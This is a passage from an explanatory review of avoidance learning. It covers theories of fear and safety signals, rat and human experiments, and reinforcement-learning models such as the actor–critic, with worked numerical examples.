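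One reply is that a dog that jumps promptly has little chance to learn that the signal is now harmless. In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston developed this idea into a theory based on expectations. The dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps, and it prefers no shock. Each jump confirms that jumping is safe, so the dog keeps jumping and never tests whether staying would bring a shock. The theory also explains why avoidance usually declines after response prevention, in which the experimenter presents the signal and blocks the way out, so that the animal has to stay and learns that no shock follows.

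Seligman and Johnston did not say how these expectations relate to fear. Solomon and colleagues had found that a dog's fear seemed to disappear but returned when they stopped it from jumping. Peter Lovibond, a psychologist who later extended the theory, proposed that expecting harm generates fear. In his account, a dog is calm when it can jump because it expects no shock, and becomes afraid when it cannot jump because it expects the shock again. Lovibond also held that such knowledge is explicit and that people can acquire it from reasoning or instruction. It is easier to accept that people have this explicit knowledge than that rats do.

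Krypotos and colleagues describe a human experiment that fits this last claim. Participants first learned to sort eight arbitrary stimuli into two categories of four. The experimenters then paired one member of the first category with shock and one member of the second with no shock, and let participants avoid shocks by pressing a button. Participants later pressed more for other members of the first category, although those stimuli had never preceded a shock and participants had learned only that they belonged to the same category.

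Expectations may not explain all persistent avoidance. Wong and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which people continued to avoid even after response prevention had given them the chance to see that the signal was harmless. A habit would persist in this way because it does not depend on what the person now expects.

### Avoidance with little fear

Fear can also fade while the shocks are still in force. To track it, researchers needed a measure separate from the avoidance response, and William Estes and B. F. Skinner had supplied one. Their procedure, which Brimer (1961) describes in a master's thesis, measures how much a tone that has preceded shock suppresses a rat's bar pressing. The rat must already be pressing steadily for the method to work. Rats with a low drive pressed so little that the tone made no visible difference until the experimenters raised their drive.

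In 1963 Kamin, Charles Brimer and Abraham Black used this kind of suppression to track fear of the warning signal during avoidance training. The signal frightened the rats less as they learned to avoid the shock reliably. In other experiments, freezing to the signal also declined as rats learned that their response prevented the shock. If a drop in fear reinforces avoidance, the response should weaken as there is less fear left to reduce, but these rats were still avoiding the shock well.

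A defender of Mowrer can argue that a little fear is enough to maintain a well-practised response. Fear also may not fade in every case. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism* reports defensive responses that persisted through long training, and proposes them as a possible reason people keep up unnecessary safety behaviours. The relation between fear and avoidance is therefore looser than Mowrer supposed, though the two may still be connected.

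Clinical evidence also suggests that fear and avoidance are loosely related. According to Krypotos and colleagues, patients in exposure therapy, who repeatedly face a feared situation, improve to a similar degree whether they leave it while their fear is high or after it has dropped. Therapists influenced by two-factor theory had kept patients in the situation until their fear fell, because they expected the relief of leaving earlier to reinforce escape.

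### Avoidance without a warning signal

Murray Sidman showed in 1953 that rats can learn to avoid shocks without a warning tone or light. In his procedure, brief shocks arrive at fixed intervals, and each response by the rat postpones the next shock. Researchers call this free-operant avoidance because the animal can respond at any time. Mowrer's original theory requires a signal that the rat comes to fear and then turns off, but Sidman's procedure has no such signal.

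Supporters of the theory answered that time could serve as the signal. When the rat has not pressed for a while, a shock is near, so the internal state that goes with a long wait could come to evoke fear. A press restarts the wait and removes that state. This is plausible because animals can track short intervals, but it is very hard to test because the experimenter can't observe the supposed signal or switch it off separately.

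Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, asked whether a lower rate of shock is enough to produce and maintain avoidance without any learned warning signal. They delivered shocks at random moments, so time was a much less reliable guide to when a shock would come. A response lowered the overall rate of shock but did not guarantee a safe period. They obtained 15 learning curves from 16 rats. Some rats began responding more almost immediately and others only after a delay, and the increase could be rapid or gradual. The rats' behaviour suggested that a lower rate of shock is enough to produce and maintain avoidance.

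A lower rate of shock also means a longer average wait for the next one, and later experiments separated the two effects. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement without shock reduction*, a summary of a 1970 paper by Hineline, rats kept pressing a lever that delayed shocks without making them less frequent. Behaviorist Book Club's *Negative reinforcement with shock-frequency increase* describes a 1976 experiment by Gardner and colleagues in which rats kept pressing even though each press postponed the next shock by only a few seconds and led to more shocks in total. A reduction in shocks cannot have reinforced those presses, so the immediate delay must have mattered. This leaves some room for the idea that a press removes a learned sense of danger, at least for a few seconds.

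### Bolles and the animal's own defences

Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that an animal in the wild may not survive its first meeting with a predator, so it cannot rely on trying out responses and keeping the ones that reduce its fear. It must already have suitable defences. He called these defences (fleeing, freezing and fighting) species-specific defence reactions, and argued that a frightened animal is largely limited to them.

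Rats learn to avoid shock much faster by running than by moving their tails, which supports Bolles. He concluded that reinforcement is unnecessary when the required response is a natural defence, because the rat will run from the tone once it learns that the tone predicts a shock. If he is right, a rat that crosses a two-compartment box may have learned no new action, but only to produce an innate reaction to a new trigger, as when it learns to freeze at a tone. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, adds that ending the warning signal matters little when the avoidance response is a natural defence. This fits Bolles's account but not Mowrer's.

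Krypotos and colleagues tested whether Pavlovian learning alone can create a tendency to avoid in people. They showed participants pictures of two geometrical objects and paired only one with shock. Then they removed the shock electrodes and gave participants a reaction-time task with symbolic approach and avoidance responses. Participants responded faster when they had to avoid the object previously paired with shock and approach the other than when they had to do the reverse. Their responses could not prevent a shock or remove the picture, so nothing in the task reinforced avoidance. This supports Bolles's general idea, although moving away from something faster is very different from learning to operate a lever.

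Rats can also learn to avoid harm through responses that are not natural defences. Bolles and Grossen found that rats can learn to prevent shock by rearing in a running wheel, though much more slowly than by running in it. Bolles thought they arrived at such responses by elimination. Shocks punish the natural defences the rat tries first, which gives other behaviour a chance to appear. But rats learn bar-pressing faster when the press gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. The shocks punish running and freezing in both cases, so elimination does not explain the difference. Something about reaching safety apparently strengthens the press.

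LeDoux and colleagues answered the broader challenge in *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017). They propose that separate circuits control defensive reactions, avoidance actions and habits, and that all of these circuits work nonconsciously. On this view, a rat that avoids the shock has learned something beyond its innate reaction to the tone. They also want to explain what reinforces the response by cellular and molecular events in particular circuits, instead of by "fear reduction". This removes the conscious feeling from the explanation, but leaves open whether those events are triggered by the end of the signal, the absence of the shock, or a sign of safety.

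Some of the best behavioural evidence for separating reaction from action is that they can interfere with each other. With standard procedures, about a quarter of rats freeze a great deal and avoid poorly. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, found that this problem disappeared when they made the shock less imminent. This is hard to explain if avoidance is simply flight, because on Fanselow and Lester's account flight occurs when danger is closest, so a less imminent shock should make it less likely. A less frightened rat may have a better chance to try the avoidance response and learn what it does. But it will also move about more, so a good test of learning needs a response that ordinary movement rarely produces.

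### Safety as a reward

In the 1930s, the Polish physiologists Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller observed that an animal's conditioned defensive reaction to a warning signal subsided when the animal made an avoidance response. This suggested a different source of reinforcement. Konorski proposed that feedback from the response causes the reaction to subside. Pressing a lever, for example, produces a sound and a feeling in the limb, and no shock follows them in a place where the animal otherwise expects one. The feedback comes to predict the absence of shock and so becomes a safety signal. This signal suppresses fear, and that suppression reinforces the response.

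This theory still has a Pavlovian and an instrumental part, but the important stimulus is now one that the response produces. This change deals with several objections to Mowrer. Krypotos and colleagues note that animals readily learn to avoid even when the warning signal stays on after the response, which, according to Mowrer, should leave their fear intact. A safety signal could still reduce that fear. Sidman's rats had no warning, but they did have feedback from their presses. If safety is rewarding, rats should also learn faster when a response takes them to a safe place, and they do.

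Animals learn about safety even when they can do nothing to avoid harm. Rats prefer a compartment where a light comes on before each unavoidable shock to one where shocks come without warning. The rat can relax whenever the light is off, even though the light does not reduce the number of shocks. Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that a safety signal also affects avoidance. Their dogs jumped a small barrier after a tone that had preceded shock, but held back after a tone that had signaled no shock.

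Fisher and Urcelay describe an earlier study of rats that turned a wheel to avoid shocks. The experimenters separately taught the rats that a tone and a shock never occurred together. When they then played the tone only if a rat turned the wheel faster than usual, the rats sped up more than a control group. When they played it only for slow turning, the rats slowed down more than the controls. The tone therefore seems to have acted as a reward, which can increase whichever behaviour earns it. If it had merely calmed or excited the rats, it would have changed their speed in the same direction both times.

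### Four experiments on rats

In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) made the feedback external so that they could add or remove it. They put rats in a chamber with a lever and gave no warning of the shocks. In the final schedule for the first experiment, a rat had 15 seconds to press the lever. If it did not, it received up to five brief foot shocks, ten seconds apart. Pressing at any point ended the cycle and started five seconds of safety, during which a tone or a burst of noise played. Then a new 15-second period began. Training took about a month.

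In the first test, seven rats could press either of two levers. Both prevented shock, but only one also produced the safety signal. After three sessions the experimenters moved the signal to the other lever, and after three more they moved it back. The rats' preference followed the signal, though the difference between the levers was not statistically reliable in the middle phase. In a later session without shocks, the rats still favoured the lever with the signal. Their presses per minute, on a square-root scale, averaged 1.2 on that lever and 0.6 on the other. Shock prevention cannot explain the preference, since both levers prevented shock equally well.

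The second experiment used the same rats and a single lever. The experimenters omitted the signal for a session, although each press still cancelled the shock and brought five seconds of safety. The rats made fewer avoidance presses. They also pressed more during the safe period, when pressing had no effect, which suggests that they had been using the signal to tell when they could stop. This increase was reliable when shocks were due after an average of 15 or 117 seconds, but not 57. The signal thus encouraged the presses that produced it and inhibited pressing while it lasted. The rats also avoided less as the average shock-free interval grew longer, as expected if fear of the chamber motivated them.

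Fernando and colleagues then tested whether the signal's value could change. In the third experiment, they played the signal to one group of rats under morphine, chosen because opioids make rewards more pleasant, and gave another group the morphine and the signal in separate sessions. Later, without the drug or shocks, the rats that had heard the signal under morphine pressed more to produce it. Amphetamine, a stimulant that can make animals work harder for signals of reward, did not have this effect.

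In the fourth experiment, the experimenters repeated the morphine treatment but withheld the signal for the first ten minutes of the test. The two groups pressed equally during that time. Once pressing produced the signal again, the group that had heard it under morphine pressed more. The rats had evidently not been pressing to get a signal they now valued more, since the difference would then have appeared at the start. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the safety signal strengthens a habit. In a related experiment, however, exposing rats to the shock under morphine reduced their avoidance even in a test without shocks. The prevented harm may therefore influence avoidance separately from the safety signal.

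In an earlier experiment, researchers taught rats that a stimulus never occurred with shock, but found that it did not reinforce a new response. A stimulus paired with sugar pellets did so in another group. Fernando and colleagues suggest that safety is rewarding only where the animal feels threatened. They draw on a theory in which one motivational system handles rewards, another handles threats, and each inhibits the other. In a dangerous place, the threat system inhibits the reward system until a safety signal quiets the threat system and the reward system rebounds. This would explain why animals work for safety in a chamber that delivers shocks but value it little elsewhere. It also preserves Mowrer's claim that avoidance needs some fear to begin with.

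### Five experiments on people

Evidence that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people was poor until recently. One earlier report used a computer game in which players pressed a pedal to avoid bombs, but it had only six participants and no statistical tests. Other studies asked people how relieved they felt after preventing a shock, but their answers do not show that relief made them more likely to respond.

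The five experiments in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) shared a design. Participants saw striped patches on a screen. Patches with stripes at one set of angles, such as close to vertical, came before an unpleasant image, while patches with stripes at another set did not. In the laboratory version, a loud 95-decibel tone replaced the image. Participants could prevent the image or tone by pressing the space bar at the right moment, which varied, so they tended to press repeatedly. If they succeeded, a coloured shape appeared for three seconds as the safety signal.

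The test used two new patches with angles halfway between the dangerous and the safe ones, so that participants could not tell whether the new patches were dangerous. Neither led to anything unpleasant, though nobody told the participants this. Responding to one patch produced the familiar safety signal, and responding to the other produced a control outcome that differed between experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Control outcome | Result |
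|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 72 | Nothing | More responses for the safety signal |
| 2 (online) | 55 | A new signal of the same shape but another colour | No difference |
| 3 (online) | 74 | A new signal of another shape and colour | More responses for the safety signal |
| 4 (laboratory) | 41 | Nothing | More responses for the safety signal |
| 5 (online, choice by mouse click) | 54 | A new signal of another shape and colour | Marginal over eight trials; more responses for the safety signal over the first four |

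The control outcomes matter because people may press simply to make something appear, a possibility that Experiments 1 and 4 cannot rule out. In Experiment 3, both patches produced a shape, and participants still responded more for the shape they had learned to associate with safety. The effect was smaller than in Experiments 1 and 4, so novelty or the pleasure of producing a visible change may have contributed to those results. Fisher and Urcelay attribute the null result of Experiment 2 to generalisation, because a square of a slightly different colour may have looked enough like the safety signal to work as one. Pigeons also generalise from a tone that has signalled safety, and they respond less the more a new tone differs from the original.

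Experiment 5 was the most demanding, since participants had to use a new response and choose between patches shown side by side. Over all eight trials, the difference in clicks fell just short of significance (p = 0.075). Fisher and Urcelay analysed the first four trials separately after noticing that responding dropped off, and in those trials the difference was significant (p = 0.023). This is weak evidence, because they chose the analysis after seeing the data. But participants also produced the trained signal more often than the new one over the whole test (2.9 times on average against 1.5), which makes the result more convincing.

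Another explanation for these results is that participants may have inferred, when the familiar safety signal appeared after a press, that the new patch was one of the dangerous ones, and pressed to protect themselves. In Experiment 5, Fisher and Urcelay asked how strongly people expected the unpleasant image after each patch. The ratings were 5.4 for the patch with the safety signal and 5.0 for the other, but the difference was not reliable. This counts somewhat against the alternative explanation, but it does not rule out a small effect of expectation, and the first four experiments did not collect these ratings for the test patches.

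Jan De Houwer and colleagues have proposed that an avoidance response works more as a sign that a particular warning does not hold this time than as a direct sign of safety. In their experiment, participants learned that pressing one key cancelled the shock after one stimulus, and pressing another key cancelled it after a second stimulus. The experimenters then added trials in which shock followed one of the keys. Participants still expected less shock when they could use that key after its usual warning, although a direct sign of safety should have lost this effect. The group had also found that the keys lowered the expectation of shock after some stimuli but not others. Their later work weakened this evidence, because the stimuli had differed in how often shock followed them.

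In each of these explanations, the absence of harm matters only if the animal expected harm. In studies where people rate their relief after preventing a shock, they report the most relief early in training, when they are presumably least sure that the response will work. The absence of harm therefore seems to be more rewarding when it is unexpected. In computational accounts such as the actor–critic model, differences between expected and actual outcomes drive learning.

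## How can avoidance learning be computed?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to get as much reward as possible over time. Its models suit avoidance because they learn from the difference between what an agent expected and what happened, so the absence of an expected shock can also produce learning. Anyone who writes such a model must also state exactly what the animal stores and what changes it, which the verbal theories often left unspecified.

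### States, values and prediction errors

A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as being in the left compartment with the tone on. In *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, a state is the whole configuration of external and internal stimuli, so it can include how long the rat has waited since its last response. A model can therefore account for avoidance of Sidman's unsignalled shocks by assigning a low value to long waits.

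A reward is a number for how good an outcome is, and harm gets a negative number. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. This depends on how the agent tends to act, so the tone predicts harm for a rat that stays put but not for one that always crosses in time. Modellers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

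If the agent has the right value for its present state, that value should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The mismatch on any one step is the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of present state

Niv and Schoenbaum (2008) describe this error as the signal that stamps in associations with whatever came before it. A positive error means that the outcome was better than expected, even if it was not good. A rat that escapes the tone, for example, avoids a shock but gains nothing else.

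Errors can also carry a bad value back to earlier events. Suppose a click comes before the tone, which already has a value of −0.75. When the tone follows the click, the error is −0.75 although no shock has arrived, and the click becomes a warning too. In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans*, Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people's brains while one cue predicted another that predicted pain, and concluded that people learn such chains in roughly this way.

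### The critic and the actor

The actor–critic model has two parts that learn from the same error. The critic stores a value for each state, and the actor stores a preference for each action in each state. After every step, both change:

new value of the state = old value + α × error

new preference for the action just taken = old preference + η × error

Here α and η are learning rates, which set how far one experience moves the stored number. The agent then chooses at random, but favours actions with higher preferences. With only two actions, crossing and staying, a common rule is:

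P(cross) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [preference for crossing − preference for staying]))

The larger β is, the more decisively the agent follows its preferences.

*A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) applied learning from such errors to avoidance. *Safety out of control* matches the two parts of the actor–critic to Mowrer's two factors. The critic does the Pavlovian learning, in which shocks after the tone give the tone a negative value. This value plays the role of fear, though the equations don't imply a feeling. The actor does the instrumental learning. When a response takes the rat from the tone to a safer state, it produces a positive error, which plays the role of relief and strengthens the response.

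Mowrer had to decide whether the end of the tone or the absence of the shock reinforced crossing. In the model, both contribute to the same prediction error, because the missing shock makes the reward 0 instead of −1 and the safe compartment has a higher value than the tone. Pressing a lever can produce a positive error even if the tone continues, provided the rat has learned that "tone on, lever just pressed" is a safe state.

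### A worked example

Let the shock be worth −1 and the safe compartment 0, with no discounting. Both learning rates are 0.5 and β is 2. The rat stays for the first two trials and gets a shock each time, then crosses on every later trial.

| Trial | Action | Error | Value of the tone afterwards | Preference for crossing minus staying | Chance of crossing next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
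| 1 | Stays, shock | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 2 | Stays, shock | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 3 | Crosses | +0.75 | −0.375 | 1.125 | 90% |
| 4 | Crosses | +0.375 | −0.1875 | 1.3125 | 93% |
| 5 | Crosses | +0.1875 | −0.094 | 1.406 | 94% |
| After many crossings | Crosses | near 0 | near 0 | near 1.5 | 95% |

On trial 3 the rat expects −0.75 and gets 0, so the error is +0.75. Half of that goes to the value of the tone and half to the preference for crossing. Each further success halves the error, because the rat has less harm left to expect. (The numbers are for illustration, but a learning rate of 0.5 is plausible for people. Roy and colleagues (2014) fitted a model of this kind to choices in a pain-avoidance task and found an average rate of 0.63.)

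By the end, the tone has almost no negative value and the rat crosses more reliably than ever. Kamin, Brimer and Black found the same pattern, with fear of the signal declining while avoidance persisted. Mowrer's theory requires some fear on every trial to maintain the response, but the actor–critic requires it only while the rat is learning, because a preference doesn't change until another error occurs.

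This also answers the objection, raised in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, that successful avoidance should extinguish quickly for lack of reinforcement. In the actor–critic, an uneventful trial that the agent fully expected produces no error, so it doesn't weaken the response. Solomon's dogs could therefore keep jumping long after the shocks had stopped. If the shocks are still on, one failure to jump produces an error close to −1 and the tone becomes frightening again.

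Some evidence suggests that the error shrinks in people. *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* compared early and late trials on which people successfully avoided harm. The early trials produced more activity in several brain regions, including the caudate nucleus and the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains dopamine cells. A shrinking error would produce this difference, but so might declining novelty or attention.

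### What dopamine adds

The model would be more than a convenient description if separate parts of the brain did these two jobs. When animals learn about rewards, bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine cells resemble the temporal-difference error. *Safety out of control* tentatively places the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum, two neighbouring regions that receive dopamine.

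Oleson and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, when a signal warned rats of a shock. Release fell if the rats could not escape the shock. When they could avoid it, release rose on trials where they went on to do so and fell on trials where they failed. So a warning of harm can produce a dopamine response usually associated with reward if the animal can avoid the harm.

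Drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors provide better evidence for two separate processes. Animals given these drugs still learn that the signal predicts shock but fail to learn the avoidance response, as expected if the drugs spare the critic and impair the actor. However, the drugs also increase freezing, and injecting them into part of the ventral striatum can suppress an avoidance response the animal has already learned. The animals may therefore fail partly because the drugs impair movement or strengthen innate defensive reactions.

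Safety is also hard to represent in the equations. If the safe compartment is given a small positive value, say 0.2, because animals work for safety signals, the value of the tone also climbs towards 0.2. The agent would then do better to seek out the tone than to sit undisturbed. *Safety out of control* suggests that the brain keeps two opposed signals, one for the prospect of safety and one for the danger, so that the overall value of a dangerous state stays negative. Dopamine might carry the safety signal and serotonin the danger signal, though the paper acknowledges that recordings from serotonin cells have not supported this.

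*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* added a safety signal to an actor–critic model to explain a sex difference in rats. Removing the signal that marked the safe period between trials made females give up avoidance sooner, but not males. Changing two parameters in the model was enough to reproduce this difference. Adjusting two parameters can fit many different results, so the model's new predictions about the signal's length and timing would be a better test than the fit.

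### When the exit is closed

In the worked example, the tone is worth nearly 0 after many crossings, so the agent should wait calmly if an experimenter shuts the door. But Solomon's dogs became afraid again when they could not jump. If the closed-door trials pass without shock, the agent expects no harm and suffers none, so there is no error and its preference for crossing does not change. In real animals, however, this treatment usually weakens avoidance.

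One repair is to add a small penalty for the effort of crossing. If the penalty is −0.1, the value of the tone settles at −0.1, and a trial on which the agent stays without shock produces a small positive error that makes staying more likely. Avoidance then declines slowly. This change does not reproduce the return of the dogs' fear, which suggests that they had kept some record of what staying would lead to.

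The tone loses its value only because the agent keeps hearing it. If someone stays away altogether, the critic gets no evidence to correct its prediction. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe a patient they call Susie, who expected people to mock her clothes and never went into coffee shops. As part of her therapy she stood outside one for an hour, noted that most people were dressed casually, and began to go in. Until then her avoidance had protected the belief. Moutoussis and colleagues add that avoidance can only slow the loss of a belief and cannot explain how the belief grew.

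### Avoidance without a separate stage of fear

An agent can also learn to avoid without giving the tone a value of its own. It can store one number for each action in each state: the total reward to expect after doing that. These numbers are action values. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, use a standard rule for learning them:

change in value of action = α × (reward + value of next action in next state − value of action)

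If both actions start at 0 and the agent receives the same two shocks, the value of staying falls to −0.5 and then −0.75, while that of crossing remains 0. The agent now prefers to cross, although it has never crossed and has had no relief to reinforce the response. If it chooses by the same rule as before, with action values in place of preferences, its chance of crossing is 82 per cent, the same as for the actor–critic.

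This agent later behaves differently. Crossing leads to 0, as expected, so success does not strengthen the response, and the chance of crossing stays at 82 per cent. The value of staying is still −0.75, so the agent expects harm again as soon as the door is closed and staying is the only option, which fits the closed-door results better. Three closed-door trials without shock then bring that value close to 0 and lower the chance of crossing to 55 per cent. This agent also need not stop crossing quickly when the shocks stop. If β is 10 instead of 2, it stays only about once in 1,800 trials, so it has almost no opportunity to learn that the shocks have stopped.

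Both agents are model-free, which means that they store how good things have turned out to be without storing what leads to what. A model-based agent, or planner, stores where each action leads and what each outcome is worth, and works out the best action when it has to choose. Wang and colleagues write the value of an action as a sum over the states it might lead to:

value of action = sum of [probability of next state × (reward + value of best action there)]

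The planner learns the probabilities from another kind of error, the difference between what happened and the probability it had assigned to that outcome. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0 that staying leads to a shock. With a learning rate of 0.5, two shocks raise that probability to 0.5 and then 0.75. A shock is worth −1, so staying is worth −0.75, and the chance of crossing is again 82 per cent.

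A planner can learn the layout of a task without shocks. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people practised a two-step choice task for 100 trials without shocks, and only later used what they had learned to avoid pain. A planner can also learn that nothing it does makes a difference. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks in one place were later bad at avoiding escapable shocks in another. *Safety out of control* cites a model in which the dogs carry over a belief that they lack control, and so never explore enough to find that the new situation is different.

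### What happens when the shock becomes harmless

Now suppose that each agent has avoided the shock for a long time, and that the shock is suddenly worth 0.

| | Actor–critic | Action values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing after two shocks | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Chance after many successful crossings | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Expected harm if the exit closes | Almost none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
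| Chance of crossing once the agent knows the shock is worth 0 | 95% | 82% | 50% |

When the planner recalculates with the new figure, crossing and staying have equal value, so any effort needed to cross makes it more likely to stay. The other two cannot use the new figure directly, because they stored only the shock's effect on their numbers and not the shock itself as an outcome. They have to relearn by staying, and the actor–critic does this very slowly because it already predicts almost no harm.

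This difference appears only if the planner's model includes the change in the shock. If the experimenter just disconnects the shock, the model still predicts that staying leads to pain, so the planner keeps crossing. Persistent avoidance after the shocks stop is therefore poor evidence of habit, since an agent that calculates every move from an outdated model would behave the same way.

Wang and colleagues used a change of this kind to look for both systems in people. Fifteen participants made two left-or-right choices that led to a coloured coin, which stood for 0, 1, 2 or 4 painful shocks. In some blocks of trials, every coin kept its value. In the others, the screen showed a colour that changed at random from trial to trial, and only a coin of that colour kept its value, while any other coin brought four shocks. A model-free learner, which relies on stored action values, cannot follow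 this rule because it doesn't predict which coin its choices will lead to. A planning model fitted participants' choices better in the blocks with the rule, and a model-free one did in the blocks without it.

This is good evidence that people can plan to avoid pain, but weaker evidence that they also have a separate model-free system, because a planner may put in less effort when the task does not demand it. The sample was also small. When no colour rule applied and the links between choices and coins were unreliable, participants made the best second choice less often than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that surprising results made them switch to planning too readily, when it would have been better to tolerate the uncertainty.

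A rat that crosses at the tone and avoids the shock shows that it learned something from the earlier shocks, but not whether the tone has a negative value for it, whether success strengthens the response, or whether it expects a shock. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by tracking fear over training, closing the exit, or changing the value of the outcome. Improvement during an unbroken run of successes favours the actor–critic here, but it could also come from an agent that was only becoming more decisive.

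### A pull towards a fixed response

None of these agents freezes. *Safety out of control* describes the neglect of innate defence as a serious gap in actor–critic accounts. Modellers fill this gap with a Pavlovian bias, a term that favours a fixed response whenever the agent expects harm, regardless of the response's outcome. Instrumental control adapts better to the situation, but according to Millner (2017) it is slower and needs more computation.

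The bias is easy to add to the worked example. Let freezing count as staying, and add to the preference for staying an amount equal to b times the harm that the tone predicts. With b at 2, the two shocks that made the agent likely to cross now hold it in place:

- After two shocks, the learned preference favours crossing by 0.75, but the bias favours freezing by 1.5. The chance of crossing is 18 per cent instead of 82.
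- If the agent happens to cross, the preference rises to 1.125 and the bias falls to 0.75. The chance of crossing jumps to 68 per cent.
- After a second success it is 87 per cent.

Success therefore strengthens the action and weakens the reaction that competes with it. As shocks accumulate, the chance of crossing falls towards 12 per cent, or to about one in 400 with b at 4. In the second case, an agent that has fully learned that staying is bad still almost never crosses. This may be what happens to the rats that freeze a great deal and avoid poorly. If a more distant shock produces a weaker bias, this would also explain why Laughlin and colleagues could help these rats by making the shock less imminent.

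The fixed response can also happen to be the one the experimenter wants. If the bias favours running over freezing, the equation gives Bolles's account of easy avoidance. An experimenter can separate the two influences by making the response harmful. Dayan (2006) describes an experiment in which pigeons learned that a lit key signalled food but lost the food whenever they pecked the key. They pecked less but did not stop. *Safety out of control* describes leashed squirrel monkeys that tended to pull at the leash when shocked. Pulling brought the next shock sooner, yet they apparently could not stop.

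In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that evolution could have preserved this bias, despite its costs, because it protects an animal while it is still learning, when an early mistake could be fatal. In their model, a weight ω sets how strongly expected punishment pushes the agent towards withdrawal, and the remaining weight goes to ordinary learned values. Simulated agents crossed a grid with painful squares 1,000 times to reach a reward. Raising ω to 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agents slower to reach the reward. At 0.9 they did badly on both measures, because they kept away from pain and lost track of the goal.

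Mahajan and colleagues got better results with a flexible weight. They tied ω to the average size of recent prediction errors, so the bias was strong when errors were large and weakened as the agent learned. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and considerably faster. The bias never disappeared, because one move in ten randomly went off course and the agent could not learn to predict this. In another maze, where the larger of two rewards lay behind a painful stretch, a fixed bias did lasting harm. The stronger the bias, the less the agents learned about the value of the path to that reward.

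Mahajan and colleagues also tested the idea on 28 people in virtual reality, who had to touch a jellyfish or draw back their hand to avoid pain. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the participants' responses made no difference during the first half of the experiment, and then the right response began to work. The researchers expected the bias to cause mistaken withdrawals and slow correct approaches, especially while the outcome was uncertain. They report that the flexible model captured both choices and reaction times, but describe the experiment as a basic test rather than an exhaustive one. Drawing back a hand is also a milder response than a rat's freezing, and the participants knew that the jellyfish were not real.

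## When is avoidance goal-directed, and when is it a habit?

An agent that plans stops crossing the box once it learns that the shock has become harmless, while an agent that relies on stored preferences keeps crossing. Researchers use the same contrast to test how a live animal controls its behaviour. They developed these tests with hungry animals working for food, and the tests are harder to apply to avoidance, where the outcome that matters is the absence of a shock.

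### Two tests with food

Outcome devaluation tests whether changing an outcome's value changes an animal's behaviour before the animal has had a chance to relearn. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rats came to dislike the food. Finally, he returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

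The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it did, the rats could taste the food and learn directly that pressing now had an unpleasant result. Without food, they can press less only by combining what they learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. Rats with moderate training did press less. But according to Campese and colleagues, devaluing the food makes no difference after long training, and the pressing has become a habit.

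An animal can also lose interest in a food by eating its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a different one. They drank about the same amount each time, so general fullness could not explain a difference between the tests. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning.

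Contingency degradation leaves the value of the outcome alone and removes its connection with the response. A simple measure of that connection is:

contingency = P(outcome if the animal responds) − P(outcome if it does not)

Suppose a rat has a 50 per cent chance of a pellet in any minute when it presses a lever and no chance otherwise, which gives a contingency of 0.5. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance is 50 per cent whether or not the rat presses, and the contingency falls to 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, so there is no obvious reason for a habit to weaken. A rat that presses to get food should stop, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

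In either test, a change in behaviour is easier to interpret than no change. An animal that keeps pressing may have a habit, or the treatment may have failed to alter the food's value.

### What to devalue when nothing happens

When a rat presses a lever for food, it gets a pellet, which the experimenter can make the rat dislike. A successful avoidance response produces several things that might count as its outcome: the shock doesn't arrive, the warning tone may stop, and a safety signal may begin. The experimenter has to choose one of these to devalue, and the test result applies only to that one.

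To devalue the absence of shock, the experimenter has to make the shock matter less, for instance by giving it with a painkiller. The rat can't discover the change while it is avoiding successfully, so it has to receive some of these less painful shocks at another time. But the shock also made the tone or the chamber frightening, and a frightened rat works harder at a protective response. After the less painful shocks, the rat may press less because it is less afraid, without considering what pressing prevents.

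An experiment based on the mouse study could test whether devaluing a shock weakens avoidance merely by reducing fear in general. A rat would learn one response that prevents a shock and another that prevents a loud noise. If devaluing the shock weakened only the first response, a general loss of fear could not be the reason.

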